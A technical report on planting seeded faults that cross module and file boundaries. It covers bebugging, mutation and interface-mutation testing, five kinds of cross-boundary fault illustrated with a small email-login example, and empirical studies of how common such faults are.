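# Constructing seeded faults that span module and file boundaries

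## What a cross-boundary fault is and why single-line mutations cannot stand in for it

A seeded fault is a defect that someone deliberately plants in working software, recording its location and effect, to measure whether reviewers or tools find it. Most seeded faults are tiny changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a call, and a careful reader of the surrounding function can see that something is wrong. A reader can't tell that a cross-boundary fault is harmful from the code on only one side of a module or file boundary, because the harm comes from how that code combines with code on the other side.

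The difference matters when a codebase is too large for one reviewer to take in, and so is usually divided among several. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer who has the whole codebase finds 80 of 100 flipped operators, and that reviewers who have one file each also find 80 between them. These scores show no loss from dividing the code, but all 100 faults sat inside single functions. The experiment therefore could not test whether reviewers with one file each miss more faults that span files, which is the loss one would most expect.

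### Faults, failures and bebugging

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and many errors never reach the outside of the system. Because the cause is "adjudged", somebody has to decide which piece of code to blame, and with a cross-boundary fault there may be no single piece to blame.

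In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg introduced the term "bebugging" for the planting of faults. He borrowed the idea from radar watching in SAGE, the American air-defence network. Operators spent eight hours at a screen looking for very rare events, such as an unidentified aircraft, and tests had shown that they stayed alert only if the system fed them some artificial ones. Since the system controlled the artificial events, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing. Weinberg proposed similarly inserting random errors into a program, recording their location and nature, and hiding the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would give an estimate of the rate at which he was removing unknown ones.

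In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM took this further by using planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find *s* of *S* planted faults and also find *n* unplanted ones, the program originally held roughly *nS/s* unplanted faults. For example, if they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 others, the estimate is 40 unplanted faults, of which 10 remain. The estimate is good only if planted and natural faults are equally easy to find, and Weinberg had already conceded that programmers cannot imitate real bugs as well as a radar system can imitate real aircraft. The problems with cross-boundary faults discussed below are a special case of this limitation.

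### Mutation testing in outline

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool applies fixed rules, called mutation operators, to a program to produce many altered copies, called mutants, usually with one small change in each. Pitest, a widely used tool for Java, has eleven default operators, including ones that swap one comparison for another, replace a returned number with zero, and delete calls to methods that return nothing. The tool then runs the program's tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. It may survive because the tests are weak or because it is equivalent, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original on every input.

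The use of such small changes rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a programmer who makes a mistake still writes a program close to the correct one. The coupling effect goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) put the second assumption as a precise question. Let Φ be the set of all programs close to a program *P*, and let μ be a small subset of Φ, the mutants. Test data *D* passes the test for a set if every program *Q* in the set either computes the intended function or gives *Q(x)* ≠ *P(x)* for some input *x* in *D*. The coupling effect holds when data that passes for μ also passes for Φ.

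There is decent evidence that it often does hold. Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, cite a finding by Just and colleagues that 73 percent of real faults have mutants coupled to them. That is a reason to trust mutants for evaluating a test suite, but evaluating a divided review is a different problem, as an example shows.

### Modules, contracts and the running example

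The argument for reading code in pieces goes back at least to *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which treated a module as a responsibility that a designer assigns rather than as a subprogram. It treated an interface as what the other modules need to know to work with that module: function names, parameters and data formats. One benefit Parnas expected from modules was comprehensibility, in that it should be possible to "study the system one module at a time".

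Whether a reader can understand one module without the others depends on how the program is divided. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that prints an alphabetical index of text. In the first, each processing step was a module, and the modules shared tables in memory. To understand the output module, a reader had to know something about three of the others. In the second, each module hid one design decision, and Parnas judged that a reader could understand each module separately, though he called this judgment subjective. He still found a mistake in the second design, whose specification fixed the order of certain lines even though the rest of the program didn't need it.

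Somebody may come to rely on an order even if nobody needs it. Parnas had made the general point a year earlier in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, which Colyer summarised in 2016 under the same title. The connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other, which include more than calls, parameters and shared data. A programmer can safely change one module only in ways that leave the other modules' assumptions true. In a later set of slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas called these assumptions "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules".

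A boundary is a line between functions, files, modules or features where one side relies on the other. A contract is what one side assumes about the other, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Unwritten contracts are common. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, described one in a comment under Colyer's summary. Hadoop's file system happened to let several threads write safely to the same output stream, although the Java specification does not require this. HBase, a database that runs on top of Hadoop, depended on that behaviour. Hadoop's new encrypted stream behaved differently and broke HBase, and the developers learned of the contract from the bug report.

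From here on, this report uses a smaller example, a website that identifies its users by email address. File A cleans up an address, and file B looks up the account.

```python
# File A
def normalise(address):
    return address.strip().lower()

# File B
def find(address):
    for user in users:
        if user.email.lower() == address.lower():
            return user
    return None
```

Code elsewhere calls `normalise()` on every address that a visitor types, both at sign-up and at sign-in:

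```python
def sign_up(typed):
    users.append(User(email=normalise(typed)))

def sign_in(typed):
    return find(normalise(typed))
```

The program handles capital letters twice, once in each file. Edit A' stops the lower-casing in one file, and edit B' switches the other to exact comparison.

```python
# Edit A', in normalise()
    return address.strip()

# Edit B', in find()
        if user.email == address:
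```

With A' alone, capitals reach `find()`, which ignores case. With B' alone, `find()` compares exactly, but `normalise()` has already put every address in lower case. Either edit could look like a sensible removal of duplicated work. With both in place, Ann registers as "ann@x.org", later types "Ann@x.org", and cannot log in, because "A" does not match "a" and `find()` returns nothing.

How would anyone establish that the fault is there? By an oracle test, which is a test that passes on the sound code and fails when the fault is present. (In testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a run was correct.)

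```python
def test_capitals_do_not_matter():
    sign_up("ann@x.org")
    assert sign_in("Ann@x.org") is not None
```

This test passes on the original and with either edit alone, but fails with both. A fault like this is a joint fault, and A' and B' are its parts. Under A' alone, the system holds an address that contains a capital letter. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, that address is not an error, because it cannot lead to a failure as long as `find()` ignores case. With B' added, the same address becomes an error, caused by A' and B' together.

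By contrast, a typical mutation of the same code changes `==` to `!=` in `find()`, so the function returns the first user whose address does *not* match. A reader can see that this is wrong from the function's name and its five lines, without reading file A.

### Why mutants cannot stand in

The coupling effect, the natural defence of using simple mutants in place of complex faults, is a claim about test data. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) states it as a property of test suites, and in Budd and colleagues' version, the set of inputs *D* carries over from μ to Φ. When the test above signs Ann in, it executes both file A and file B, whoever is responsible for them. A reviewer who holds only file A executes nothing and never sees the comparison. So even if the coupling effect always held, it would give no reason to think that a reviewer who spots flipped operators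 in one file would also spot a lockout that takes two files to produce.

Mutants also differ in form from many real bugs. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), Stein, Herbold and colleagues tried to rebuild 397 real bugs from five Java projects. They represented each file as a syntax tree and searched for a sequence of mutations that would turn the fixed tree into the buggy one. Pitest's eleven operators fully recreated 14 of 471 file changes, about 3 percent. Adding five operators raised the total to 27.

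That is a demanding standard, since a mutant can behave like a real bug without matching its text. The researchers also left out operators that alter a method's interface, because they did not consider such changes small, so their tools could not have produced some cross-boundary faults. But the bugs were mostly not large, and Stein and colleagues still think the competent programmer hypothesis is probably true. In their account, the main obstacle was that a bug can involve a dependency outside the method under repair, such as a call to another method. An operator would then have to choose a suitable call from everything in the program and a suitable place to put it, and the odds of doing so at random are close to zero.

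Researchers combine mutants into higher-order mutants, but pairing mutants at random yields very few joint faults. Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016), in *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, paired mutants at random within classes across 17 Java projects. In 13 of 10,153 pairs, the tests caught the pair but neither edit alone, as in the email example. The total includes many pairs in which the tests had already caught one edit, so the rate among pairs in which both edits survived alone must be higher. However, surviving the existing tests doesn't show that an edit is harmless, and both edits were always in the same class.

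A directed search also misses joint faults if its criterion excludes them. Wong and colleagues searched for combinations that are harder to catch than their ingredients. *T<sub>h</sub>* is the set of tests that kill the combination, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the set that kills ingredient *i* alone. They required *T<sub>h</sub>* to be non-empty and to lie inside the intersection of all the *T<sub>i</sub>*, so every test that catches the combination must also catch each ingredient by itself. This rules out joint faults, for which all the *T<sub>i</sub>* are empty and *T<sub>h</sub>* is not. The combinations they found mostly lay within one class, often within one method, probably because neighbouring edits are more likely to interact.

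### Edited in several files, or understood from several files

It is easy to confuse a fault that someone edited in several files with a fault that a reader needs several files to understand. Suppose a programmer believes that a day has 42 hours and writes that number into three files. The repair touches all three, but each line is wrong on its face, and three reviewers working separately would each catch their own copy. Now suppose that `find()` had always compared addresses exactly. Edit A' alone would then lock Ann out. The change is one line in one file, and a reader of that file still could not tell that it does any harm. (This is a contract-violation fault, the kind of cross-boundary fault that needs only one edit.)

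Counts of changed files or lines are therefore poor guides to how well piecewise review will detect a fault. Wong and colleagues cite two studies in which more than 70 percent and more than 50 percent of real faults involved more than two locations, but those locations may all be in one function, so the percentages don't show how many faults cross boundaries. In the data of Stein and colleagues, most fixes changed exactly one file, yet dependencies outside the edited method were the main reason mutation could not recreate the bugs. Selecting cross-boundary faults by the number of files in the fix would discard most of those bugs and keep the 42-hour day example.

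## Choosing the kind of fault to plant

A fault is called a "contract violation" or a "joint fault" according to how many edits it takes. Someone who plants faults must also decide what links the two sides of the boundary. The link may be a value that travels from one file to another, a pair of features that handle the same data, or a necessary change that is missing from one side. With the first two, these make five kinds of fault. The kinds overlap, since a dangerous data path, for instance, can take one edit or two to create. In practice, they differ in what a reviewer has to keep in mind to see the harm.

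### Five kinds of cross-boundary fault

The examples extend the email website. Each consists of two lines from different files, with comments that would not appear in the planted code. Here is a contract violation made by one edit:

```python
SESSION_LENGTH = 60                      # settings.py (was 3600)
expires = time.time() + SESSION_LENGTH   # login.py
```

Python's clock counts in seconds, so the edit logs everyone out after a minute instead of an hour. Sixty looks reasonable as a number of minutes, and a reader of `settings.py` can't tell which unit `login.py` expects. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to know both the value in `settings.py` and the unit `login.py` uses. The same kind of fault can be planted by changing a default, returning a list oldest first when it used to be in another order, or returning an empty string instead of `None`.

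Real contract violations can look just as trivial. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a crash in the MariaDB database whose fix changed one return statement in `const_item()`, which reports whether an expression is constant. The query optimiser relied on this result when moving conditions between parts of a query, and a wrong result led to an invalid plan. The paper's other case is a function in a Linux driver that releases a lock on whatever pointer it receives. The function looks correct in isolation, but its callers pass it a null pointer on certain error paths.

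A reviewer who already knows a function's contract may spot a mishandled error value without reading the function's code. In an example from *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Linux driver uses the result of `devm_kasprintf()` without checking for null. Only the code of a helper that `devm_kasprintf()` calls shows that it can return null when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently judged such code safe when it saw only the calling function, but identified the missing check when it also had the code of `devm_kasprintf()` and the helper. An experienced kernel programmer might not need that code. It is therefore safer to break a contract specific to one project than one from a well-known library.

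The email lockout is the model for a joint fault:

```python
return address.strip()       # File A (was address.strip().lower())
if user.email == address:    # File B (was a comparison that ignored case)
```

The reviewer has to know that file A lets capitals through and that file B treats "A" and "a" as different. The finished code is the same as in the one-edit lockout, which is a contract violation, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which of the two faults was planted.

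The joint fault is more useful to the experimenter, though, because it comes with harmless twins, which are versions of the code that contain one part of the fault without the other and so work correctly. If a reviewer makes the same complaint about file A in the faulty version and in the twin where file B still ignores case, the complaint is no evidence that the reviewer connected the two files. Joint faults also behave differently when people review changes one at a time. Whoever reviews the first part is right to approve it, because it does no harm until the second part is added.

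In a data-path fault, an unsafe value enters in one file and does its damage in another:

```python
save(form.picture.name, form.picture.data)   # upload.py
open("pictures/" + name, "wb").write(data)   # storage.py, inside save()
```

The visitor chooses the picture's name. If the name is `../settings.py`, the site overwrites its own settings. The reviewer has to know where the name came from, where it ends up, and that no code in between cleans it.

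A feature interaction needs two features that work separately and fail together:

```python
if MERGE_TAGS: address = re.sub(r"\+[^@]*", "", address)        # tags.py
if FAMILY: child.email = parent.email.replace("@", "+child@")   # family.py
```

One feature treats "ann+news@x.org" as "ann@x.org", so that nobody can open several accounts with one mailbox. Another gives Ann's child the address "ann+child@x.org". On a site with both features, the child types that address and ends up in Ann's account. To find the fault, the reviewer has to know what each feature does to an address and that a site can switch both on. Neither feature's code calls the other's, so the reviewer can't get from one file to the other by following calls.

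The last kind is the missing counterpart, where a programmer changes one side and forgets the other:

```python
STATES = ["active", "closed", "suspended"]   # accounts.py ("suspended" is new)
if user.state != "closed": log_in(user)      # login.py (unchanged)
```

Suspended users can still log in. This resembles a contract violation, but somebody wanted the edit, so the repair is to finish it rather than undo it. The reviewer has to keep in mind the new state and every place where the code treats users differently by state. The line that needs repair was correct until the change, and it is in a file that nobody touched.

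Unfinished changes of this sort are a known difficulty in hardware design. In *HWE-Bench*, Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 417 real bug fixes from six open-source hardware projects and found that a fix commonly spans design logic, configuration and test components. When AI agents tried to repair the bugs, coordinating these components was one of three stages at which they failed. The agents had a bug report and the whole repository, so even a programmer who can see all the code can miss a matching change that the fix needs elsewhere.

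### How common such faults are

The oldest figures concern interface faults, which are a broader category. Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a satellite mission planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly in FORTRAN. Programmers filled in a form for each change, and the researchers sorted 215 errors from 33 months of these forms into five classes. An interface error involved "structures existing outside the module's local environment" that the module used, such as a wrong subroutine call or a wrong declaration of shared data. A module was a single subroutine or the main program, so these boundaries lay between functions rather than files.

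Interface errors were the largest class, with 87 of 222 classifications (39 percent), followed by computation errors with 19 percent. Some errors went into more than one class. The share of cross-boundary faults was probably lower than 39 percent, because the interface class included calls that left out a required argument, and many modern compilers reject those. Basili and Perricone also admitted that they defined the classes only roughly and that another analyst might have sorted the errors differently.

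In 33 of the 87 interface errors in their study, the programmer left something out rather than writing something wrong. Omissions made up 27 of the 50 interface errors in new modules, but only 6 of the 37 in modules adapted from older programs. Missing counterparts are a natural way to add omissions to a seeded set that would otherwise contain only altered lines. After merging repeated instances of the same mistake, the researchers also found that 155 of the resulting 174 errors needed a change to only one module, so here too the number of places edited is a poor guide to whether a fault crosses a module boundary.

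Perry and Evangelist found a higher share of interface faults in one large system at AT&T Bell Laboratories, in an analysis they began to report in 1985 and completed in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987). Perry and Stieg (1992) give that share as 68 percent in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*. For their own study, they surveyed programmers who had worked on one release of a system of more than a million lines of C. Whoever had handled each design or coding fault was asked to choose the closest of 22 types, and about two-thirds of the questionnaires came back. Under a definition taken from Perry and Evangelist, 49 percent of the faults were interface faults, and these accounted for 56 percent of the estimated effort of fixing.

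The 49 percent figure is imprecise too. Perry and Stieg counted 16 of the 22 types as interface faults, including race conditions and problems with the system that managed changes to the code. Three types, which together make up 17 percent, are closer to the kinds described above: unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8.0 percent), poor coordination with other changes (4.9 percent) and unexpected dependencies on work in other releases (4.4 percent). Programmers answered from memory one to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

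On the other hand, the survey covered only faults found in testing, after three to five people had formally reviewed the code. It therefore samples the faults that review missed, which a seeded set should resemble, but it doesn't show how many faults of each type the reviewers caught. Programmers could reproduce 78 percent of the unexpected dependencies at will, so a fault of this type often suits a simple oracle test.

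Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, measured how often the harm occurs in a different function from the one that needs repair. They took 769 published vulnerabilities from 53 C and C++ products. For each, they identified the patch statements, which the fix added, deleted or modified, and the triggering statements, where the program first goes wrong. A tool proposed the triggering statements, and at least two researchers checked each case. They called a vulnerability inter-procedural if a patch statement and a triggering statement lie in different functions and the triggering statement depends on the patch statement through data or control flow. They found that 24.3 percent of the vulnerabilities were inter-procedural, with an average of 2.8 functions on the path from patch to trigger, counting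 both ends.

One of the study's examples comes from the media library FFmpeg. The function `dwt_decode53()` reads an array at position `ndeclevels - 1`, which lies before the start of the array if `ndeclevels` is zero. The fix adds a check for zero to its caller, `ff_dwt_decode()`. Both functions are in the same file, so a reviewer with that file would have had both parts of the fault. The share of vulnerabilities that cross files must therefore be smaller than a quarter, but the study doesn't include that figure.

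In other ways a quarter may be too low. For faults where a program fails to release a resource, the researchers placed the trigger at the end of the function that needs repair, so these faults could never count as inter-procedural. Even when the patch and trigger are in the same function, the fault may do harm only if a caller passes a bad value. This is partly why *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reports that more than 90 percent of functions cannot be judged without context.

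The vulnerability study by Li and colleagues also tested a shortcut for finding such cases. Earlier researchers had called a vulnerability inter-procedural whenever its fix touched several functions. Measured against the checked labels, that rule missed 90.9 percent of the inter-procedural vulnerabilities, and only 7.8 percent of the ones it selected were correct. Anyone who searches real fixes for faults to imitate should therefore look for the trigger. (Counts of edited files, such as those for Hunk4J, a collection of Java bugs, are more useful for measuring distance.)

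There is a little evidence that reading one function at a time makes these vulnerabilities harder to detect. Li and colleagues ran five machine-learning detectors on the functions that needed repair. Every detector scored 4 to 7 points lower on F1 when the vulnerability was inter-procedural. F1 is a percentage score that combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. But the detectors also flagged roughly three-quarters or more of the functions they should have passed, so they are poor substitutes for a competent reviewer.

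### Matching the kind to the question

The choice of fault should start from the question one wants to answer about review. For each kind of fault, the table lists the question it suits, the minimum number of oracle test runs needed to show that the fault behaves as intended, and a common mistake.

| Kind | Question it suits | Runs of the oracle test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract violation | Do reviewers with one file each miss broken assumptions between files? | 2: sound and faulty code | A name, type or comment reveals the contract |
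| Joint fault | Do reviewers connect two files, or only object to odd lines? | 4 for two parts: neither, each alone, both | One part does harm by itself |
| Data path | Does dividing the code hide security holes? | 2, with a hostile input | The receiving line looks unsafe whatever feeds it |
| Feature interaction | Does giving each reviewer one feature hide clashes between features? | 5: the faulty code under all four settings, the sound code with both features on | Nobody had decided what the program should do with both on |
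| Missing counterpart | Do reviewers of a change notice what it left out? | 2: the finished and the half-finished change | The test uses the code from before the change as the sound version |

Contract violations are the easiest kind of fault to verify, because each is a single edit, and the oracle test either fails with that edit in place or doesn't. They are a reasonable default if nothing in the question favours another kind.

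A missing counterpart takes more work to plant than it first appears, because the sound version used as the baseline must contain the finished change. A test that suspended users cannot log in makes no sense on the original website, where no user could be suspended. The experimenter therefore writes both sides of the change and then undoes one. A project's history can save much of this work, because a past commit that correctly changed both sides already contains the finished version.

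The joint fault is the easiest to get wrong. A fault with *k* parts has 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations to run, so the email fault needs four runs and a three-part fault needs eight. The bigger problem is establishing that each part is harmless alone, because that has to be true across the whole program, not just in the two files. Edit A' leaves capitals in stored addresses. If a newsletter feature elsewhere removes duplicates by comparing stored addresses exactly, Ann may get two copies, so A' is not harmless. The oracle test would still pass with A' alone, since it only checks whether Ann can sign in. A reviewer who objected to A' would then be right, but the experimenter would record a false alarm.

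Joint faults are worth this trouble when the experiment has to show why a reviewer objected. Contract violations take less work and are enough if the experiment only has to measure how many faults a divided review misses.

### Why results for one kind do not carry over

Finding each kind of fault requires different knowledge, so a way of dividing the code, or of making up for the division, can work for one kind and fail for another. For example, giving each reviewer one file together with the code of every function it calls, directly or indirectly, would help with the null pointer from `devm_kasprintf()`, because the missing information is in the called functions. It would not help with the child who ends up in Ann's account, because neither feature calls the other.

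The direction of the dependency matters even within one kind of fault. In 18.1 percent of all vulnerabilities in Li and colleagues' data, the function that needed repair called the function where the harm occurred, directly or through others. In another 6.2 percent, the harm came after the function that needed repair had returned. For example, a function in Linux's ext4 file system checks a disk's descriptors, and after it returns, its caller writes outside the bounds of an array. Showing reviewers the called functions could help with the larger group but not with the smaller one. A seeded set drawn only from the larger group would make this remedy look nearly complete.

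Mixing the kinds and reporting one total does not solve the problem, because the total depends on the mix. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers with the whole codebase find 80 percent of both data-path faults and feature interactions. Under piecewise review, in which each reviewer sees only one piece, they find 75 percent of the data-path faults but 30 percent of the feature interactions. With 80 data-path faults and 20 feature interactions, the total found falls from 80 to 66. With the proportions reversed, it falls from 80 to 39, although the reviewers are equally good in both cases. There is no agreed mix to copy, since none of the studies above reports the natural proportions of the five kinds. An experiment with several kinds should therefore report a separate score for each, with enough faults of each kind to make that score meaningful.

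## Planting faults by rule at the calls between units

A program can plant thousands of contract violations if its rules apply to the places where units meet. Interface mutation, which Márcio Delamaro, José Carlos Maldonado and Aditya Mathur developed in the 1990s, applies mutation operators only where one function calls another, whereas ordinary mutation applies them anywhere in a file.

### One connection at a time

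The method starts from a single connection, where one function (the caller) calls another (the callee). Delamaro, Maldonado and colleagues (1998), in *Interface Mutation Test Adequacy Criterion*, worked in C, where data can cross a connection as an argument passed by value or by reference, through a global variable, or as a returned value. Their tool makes small changes, one at a time, to the data that crosses or to something that directly affects it, then moves on to the next connection.

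Delamaro and Maldonado, in *Teste de Integração*, list 33 operators, of which nine change the call and 24 change the body of the callee. These are the main ones:

| Operator | Where it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ArgSwiAli | The call | Swaps two arguments of compatible types |
| ArgIncDec | The call | Adds 1 to an argument or subtracts 1 from it |
| ArgRepReq | The call | Replaces an argument with a special value, such as 0, -1 or the largest integer |
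| ArgDel | The call | Leaves out an argument |
| FunCalDel | The call | Removes the call, or puts a constant in place of its result |
| DirVarRep (six operators) | The callee | Replaces a parameter or shared global with another variable or a constant |
| IndVarRep (six operators) | The callee | Does the same to local variables and constants that affect a parameter, global or returned value |
| RetStaRep | The callee | Returns the expression from one of the function's other return statements |

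Suppose the email website locks an account after too many wrong passwords, and a limit of zero means that the account has no limit.

```python
# login.py, the caller
def may_try(user):
    return not locked_out(user.failures, user.limit)

# limits.py, the callee
def locked_out(failures, limit):
    if limit == 0:
        return False
    return failures >= limit
```

Here are three of the operators, each applied separately:

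```python
    return not locked_out(user.limit, user.failures)   # ArgSwiAli, login.py

        return failures >= limit   # RetStaRep, limits.py (was return False)

    return not False               # FunCalDel, login.py
```

After the swap, one wrong password locks out a user with a limit of five, because `locked_out()` takes 5 as the number of failures and 1 as the limit. Nothing in `login.py` shows which argument `locked_out()` takes first, and `limits.py` is unchanged and correct. The swap is therefore a true contract violation, but it would not be one in a project that names arguments at each call, as in `locked_out(limit=user.failures)`.

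The other two edits are much easier to spot. RetStaRep locks out everyone who has no limit and leaves a function that returns the same expression whether or not the limit is zero. FunCalDel turns off the lockout and leaves `not False` in the code, which a programmer is unlikely to write on purpose.

These mutants differ so much because Delamaro and colleagues were interested in where wrong values travel. They counted an integration error when a wrong value enters the callee and leads to a failure, or when the callee receives correct values but returns a wrong one that later leads to a failure. This definition doesn't specify where the mistake is, so an arithmetic mistake inside the callee qualifies if the result reaches the caller, even if anyone reading the callee would notice it. A cross-boundary fault has to meet a stricter condition, based on what a reader needs to know to notice it.

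Operators that change the callee raise a further difficulty that edits at the call don't. The method tests one connection at a time, so a mutation inside the callee should affect only the chosen call. The tool ensures this with a switch that turns the mutation on just before that call and off when the callee returns. But the switch would show a reviewer where to look, so someone planting faults for review has to leave it out. The edit then affects every caller, and the record of the fault should list them all.

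Edits at the call were also enough to find most of the faults in the main experiment on interface mutation. Delamaro and colleagues used SPACE, a program of about 4,500 lines written for the European Space Agency, with 33 recorded faults from its development. In ten rounds, they reinserted the harder faults, which fewer than 10 percent of the test inputs revealed, and selected tests by their ability to kill interface mutants. The selected tests revealed 155 of the 159 reinserted faults. The mutants made at the call, which numbered at most 447, were enough for 142 of them.

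That is good evidence for using interface mutants to choose tests. But the development record classed only three of the 33 faults as interface faults, so most of the faults the tests revealed were of other kinds. The experiment also involved no reviewers, so its results, like the coupling effect, concern only tests.

### Inheritance, overriding and access

In object-oriented code, one class can depend on another without an ordinary call between them, because a subclass inherits data and methods from its parent. It can also override an inherited method with its own version. *Test Case Generation using Mutation Operators and Fault Classification* (Jeevarathinam and Thanamani, 2010) lists 24 operators that Ma and colleagues designed for Java classes. Seven concern inheritance and overriding, and one changes which other classes may use a variable or method. The rest cover matters such as polymorphism,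 where the same call can run different methods depending on the object's type. A later paper, *Code-Aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Gargantini and colleagues, 2019), lists the operators of the Java tool muJava, which also include inserting, deleting and changing type casts.

One of the overriding operators moves the line that calls the parent's version of a method. Suppose that child accounts on the website allow only three wrong passwords:

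```python
class ChildAccount(Account):     # child.py
    def reset(self):
        super().reset()          # runs Account.reset(), in account.py
        self.limit = 3
```

If `Account.reset()` sets the limit to ten, swapping the last two lines gives children ten attempts. A reader of `child.py` can't tell that the parent changes the limit. But many programmers call the parent's version first out of habit, so a reviewer might object to the order without knowing that it causes any harm.

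Deleting an overriding method leaves even less for a reviewer to notice. If the class for suspended accounts loses its own `may_log_in()`, which returned `False`, it inherits the parent's version and suspended users can log in. No remaining line in the file looks odd, and the reader has to know what the parent does to see why the missing method matters. This is an easy way to plant an omission, provided no comment or neighbouring method mentions the deleted one.

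The access operator is much less useful because making a private variable public usually changes nothing when the program runs. Jeevarathinam and Thanamani note that a poor choice of access may cause trouble only later, when someone combines the class with others, modifies it or inherits from it. Until then no oracle test can fail, so the edit does not count as a seeded fault.

### Which mutants take two classes to detect

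*Generating Class-Level Integration Tests Using Call Site Information* (Derakhshanfar, Devroey and colleagues, 2020) describes CLING, a tool that takes a calling class and a called class and looks for pairs of branches, one in each, that a single test could execute. It then searches for tests that call the calling class and cover as many of these pairs as possible. The researchers ran CLING on 140 pairs of classes from five Java projects and mutated the called class using Pitest with all its operators. For comparison, they used EvoSuite and Randoop to generate unit tests for each class separately.

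By the researchers' measure of the gain in mutation score, CLING's tests killed an average of 7.7 percent of the mutants that EvoSuite's tests for both classes had missed. The corresponding gain over Randoop was 13.5 percent. Alone, though, CLING's tests killed fewer mutants than EvoSuite's tests of the called class, 20.0 percent against 35.4 percent.

Derakhshanfar and colleagues classed ten of Pitest's operators as integration-level because they resemble RetStaRep or FunCalDel. The counts for these ten add up to 5,612 of the 13,248 mutants that CLING's tests killed and EvoSuite's did not, or 42 percent. The most productive operator, with 1,983, was one of the ten, but the second, with 1,638, was an ordinary operator that negates conditions. Ordinary operators therefore supply many mutants that need a test of both classes, and someone looking for candidates shouldn't discard a mutant just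 because its operator has nothing to do with calls. Because these figures are counts rather than rates, they don't show that an integration-level mutant is more likely than any other to need such a test.

A fault that only a test of two classes catches may still be visible to someone reading just one of them. In one of the study's examples, a method in the called class returns true where it should return false. EvoSuite's tests of that class ran the changed line but never checked the result. CLING's test caught the fault because the wrong value changed what the calling class returned. A person reading the method might have seen the mistake straight away. Survival under unit tests is therefore a useful first filter, but each surviving mutant also needs a check that the fault can't be spotted by reading either class alone.

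CLING's tests also exposed 25 faults in the original code that the unit tests had missed, all caused by wrong assumptions about the called class. Developers had already fixed or marked seven of these, and 14 concerned code that was no longer relevant. These faults are better models for a seeded set than most mutants, since programmers actually made them.

### Changing the message instead of the code

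Larger components often exchange messages over a network or another channel instead of calling each other's functions. Viganò, Cornejo and colleagues argue in *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) that interface mutation can't imitate the faults that arise in these exchanges. Their alternative alters the messages while the system runs and leaves the components' logic unchanged. It also works when one component is a simulator or a purchased device whose code nobody can edit.

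To use DaMAT, an engineer first describes each type of message in a table, giving the position and type of every item and the operators that can alter it. DaMAT turns the table into functions that alter the data. The engineer then adds calls to these functions at the points where the components communicate, and DaMAT runs the tests once for each alteration. One operator replaces a normal value with one just outside the permitted range, for example below 8.5 or above 14.5 volts when the range is 8.5 to 14.5. Others shift a value by a fixed amount or repeat an old reading as if a sensor had stuck.

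Viganò and colleagues applied this to software for satellites already in orbit. The tests for one satellite's attitude control, which keeps it pointing the right way, exercised 100 alterations and caught 45. The other 55 were not equivalent mutants, since each produced a visible difference that a better test could have checked. The engineers had chosen the altered values from the specification because the system ought to react to them. Choosing them took five to ten minutes per operator.

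An altered message cannot serve as a seeded fault in a review, because the change is made outside the code under review, so there is no faulty line to find. But the method produces a list of wrong messages that matter, and the experimenter can choose one and write an ordinary edit that produces it. For example, if the website sends a link's lifetime to a separate mailing service, an edit could make the website send seconds where the service expects minutes. The sender's code would look sensible and the receiver's would be unchanged, as in the session-length example.

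### Combining edits

All the operators so far make one edit, but a joint fault needs at least two. The natural source of pairs is the work on higher-order mutants, which combine single edits. Most of these mutants are no harder to detect than the edits they combine, because a test that catches one of the edits usually catches the combination too. Jia and Harman therefore singled out the harder ones, which they called strongly subsuming. Wong and colleagues searched for these combinations.

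Adding a second mistake can make the first harder to find, because each can hide a symptom of the other. In the earlier `locked_out()` example, suppose we change `limit == 0` to `limit != 0`, and `>=` to `<`. Consider three tests: a user with no limit and one wrong password should get another try, a user with a limit of five and one wrong password should too, and a user with a limit of five and five wrong passwords should not. The first edit alone fails the first and third tests, and the second edit alone fails the second and third. With both edits, the function returns `False` for all three users, so only the third test fails.

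Wong and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of such combinations contain at most four edits, and used this and other regularities to guide a search. In three Java programs of roughly 90,000 to 109,000 lines, the search found between 44,496 and 576,725 combinations per program, while an earlier genetic search found at most one.

These combinations are the wrong kind for cross-boundary work, however, because each change in them does harm alone. The same is true of a third type of combination, found in *SWE-smith*. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced about 50,000 bugs in 128 Python projects to train AI agents that repair software. Most of these bugs changed a single function or class. To get tasks that needed edits in several places, the researchers merged bugs from the same file, or from different files in the same directory. Each merged bug had already broken at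 least one test by itself.

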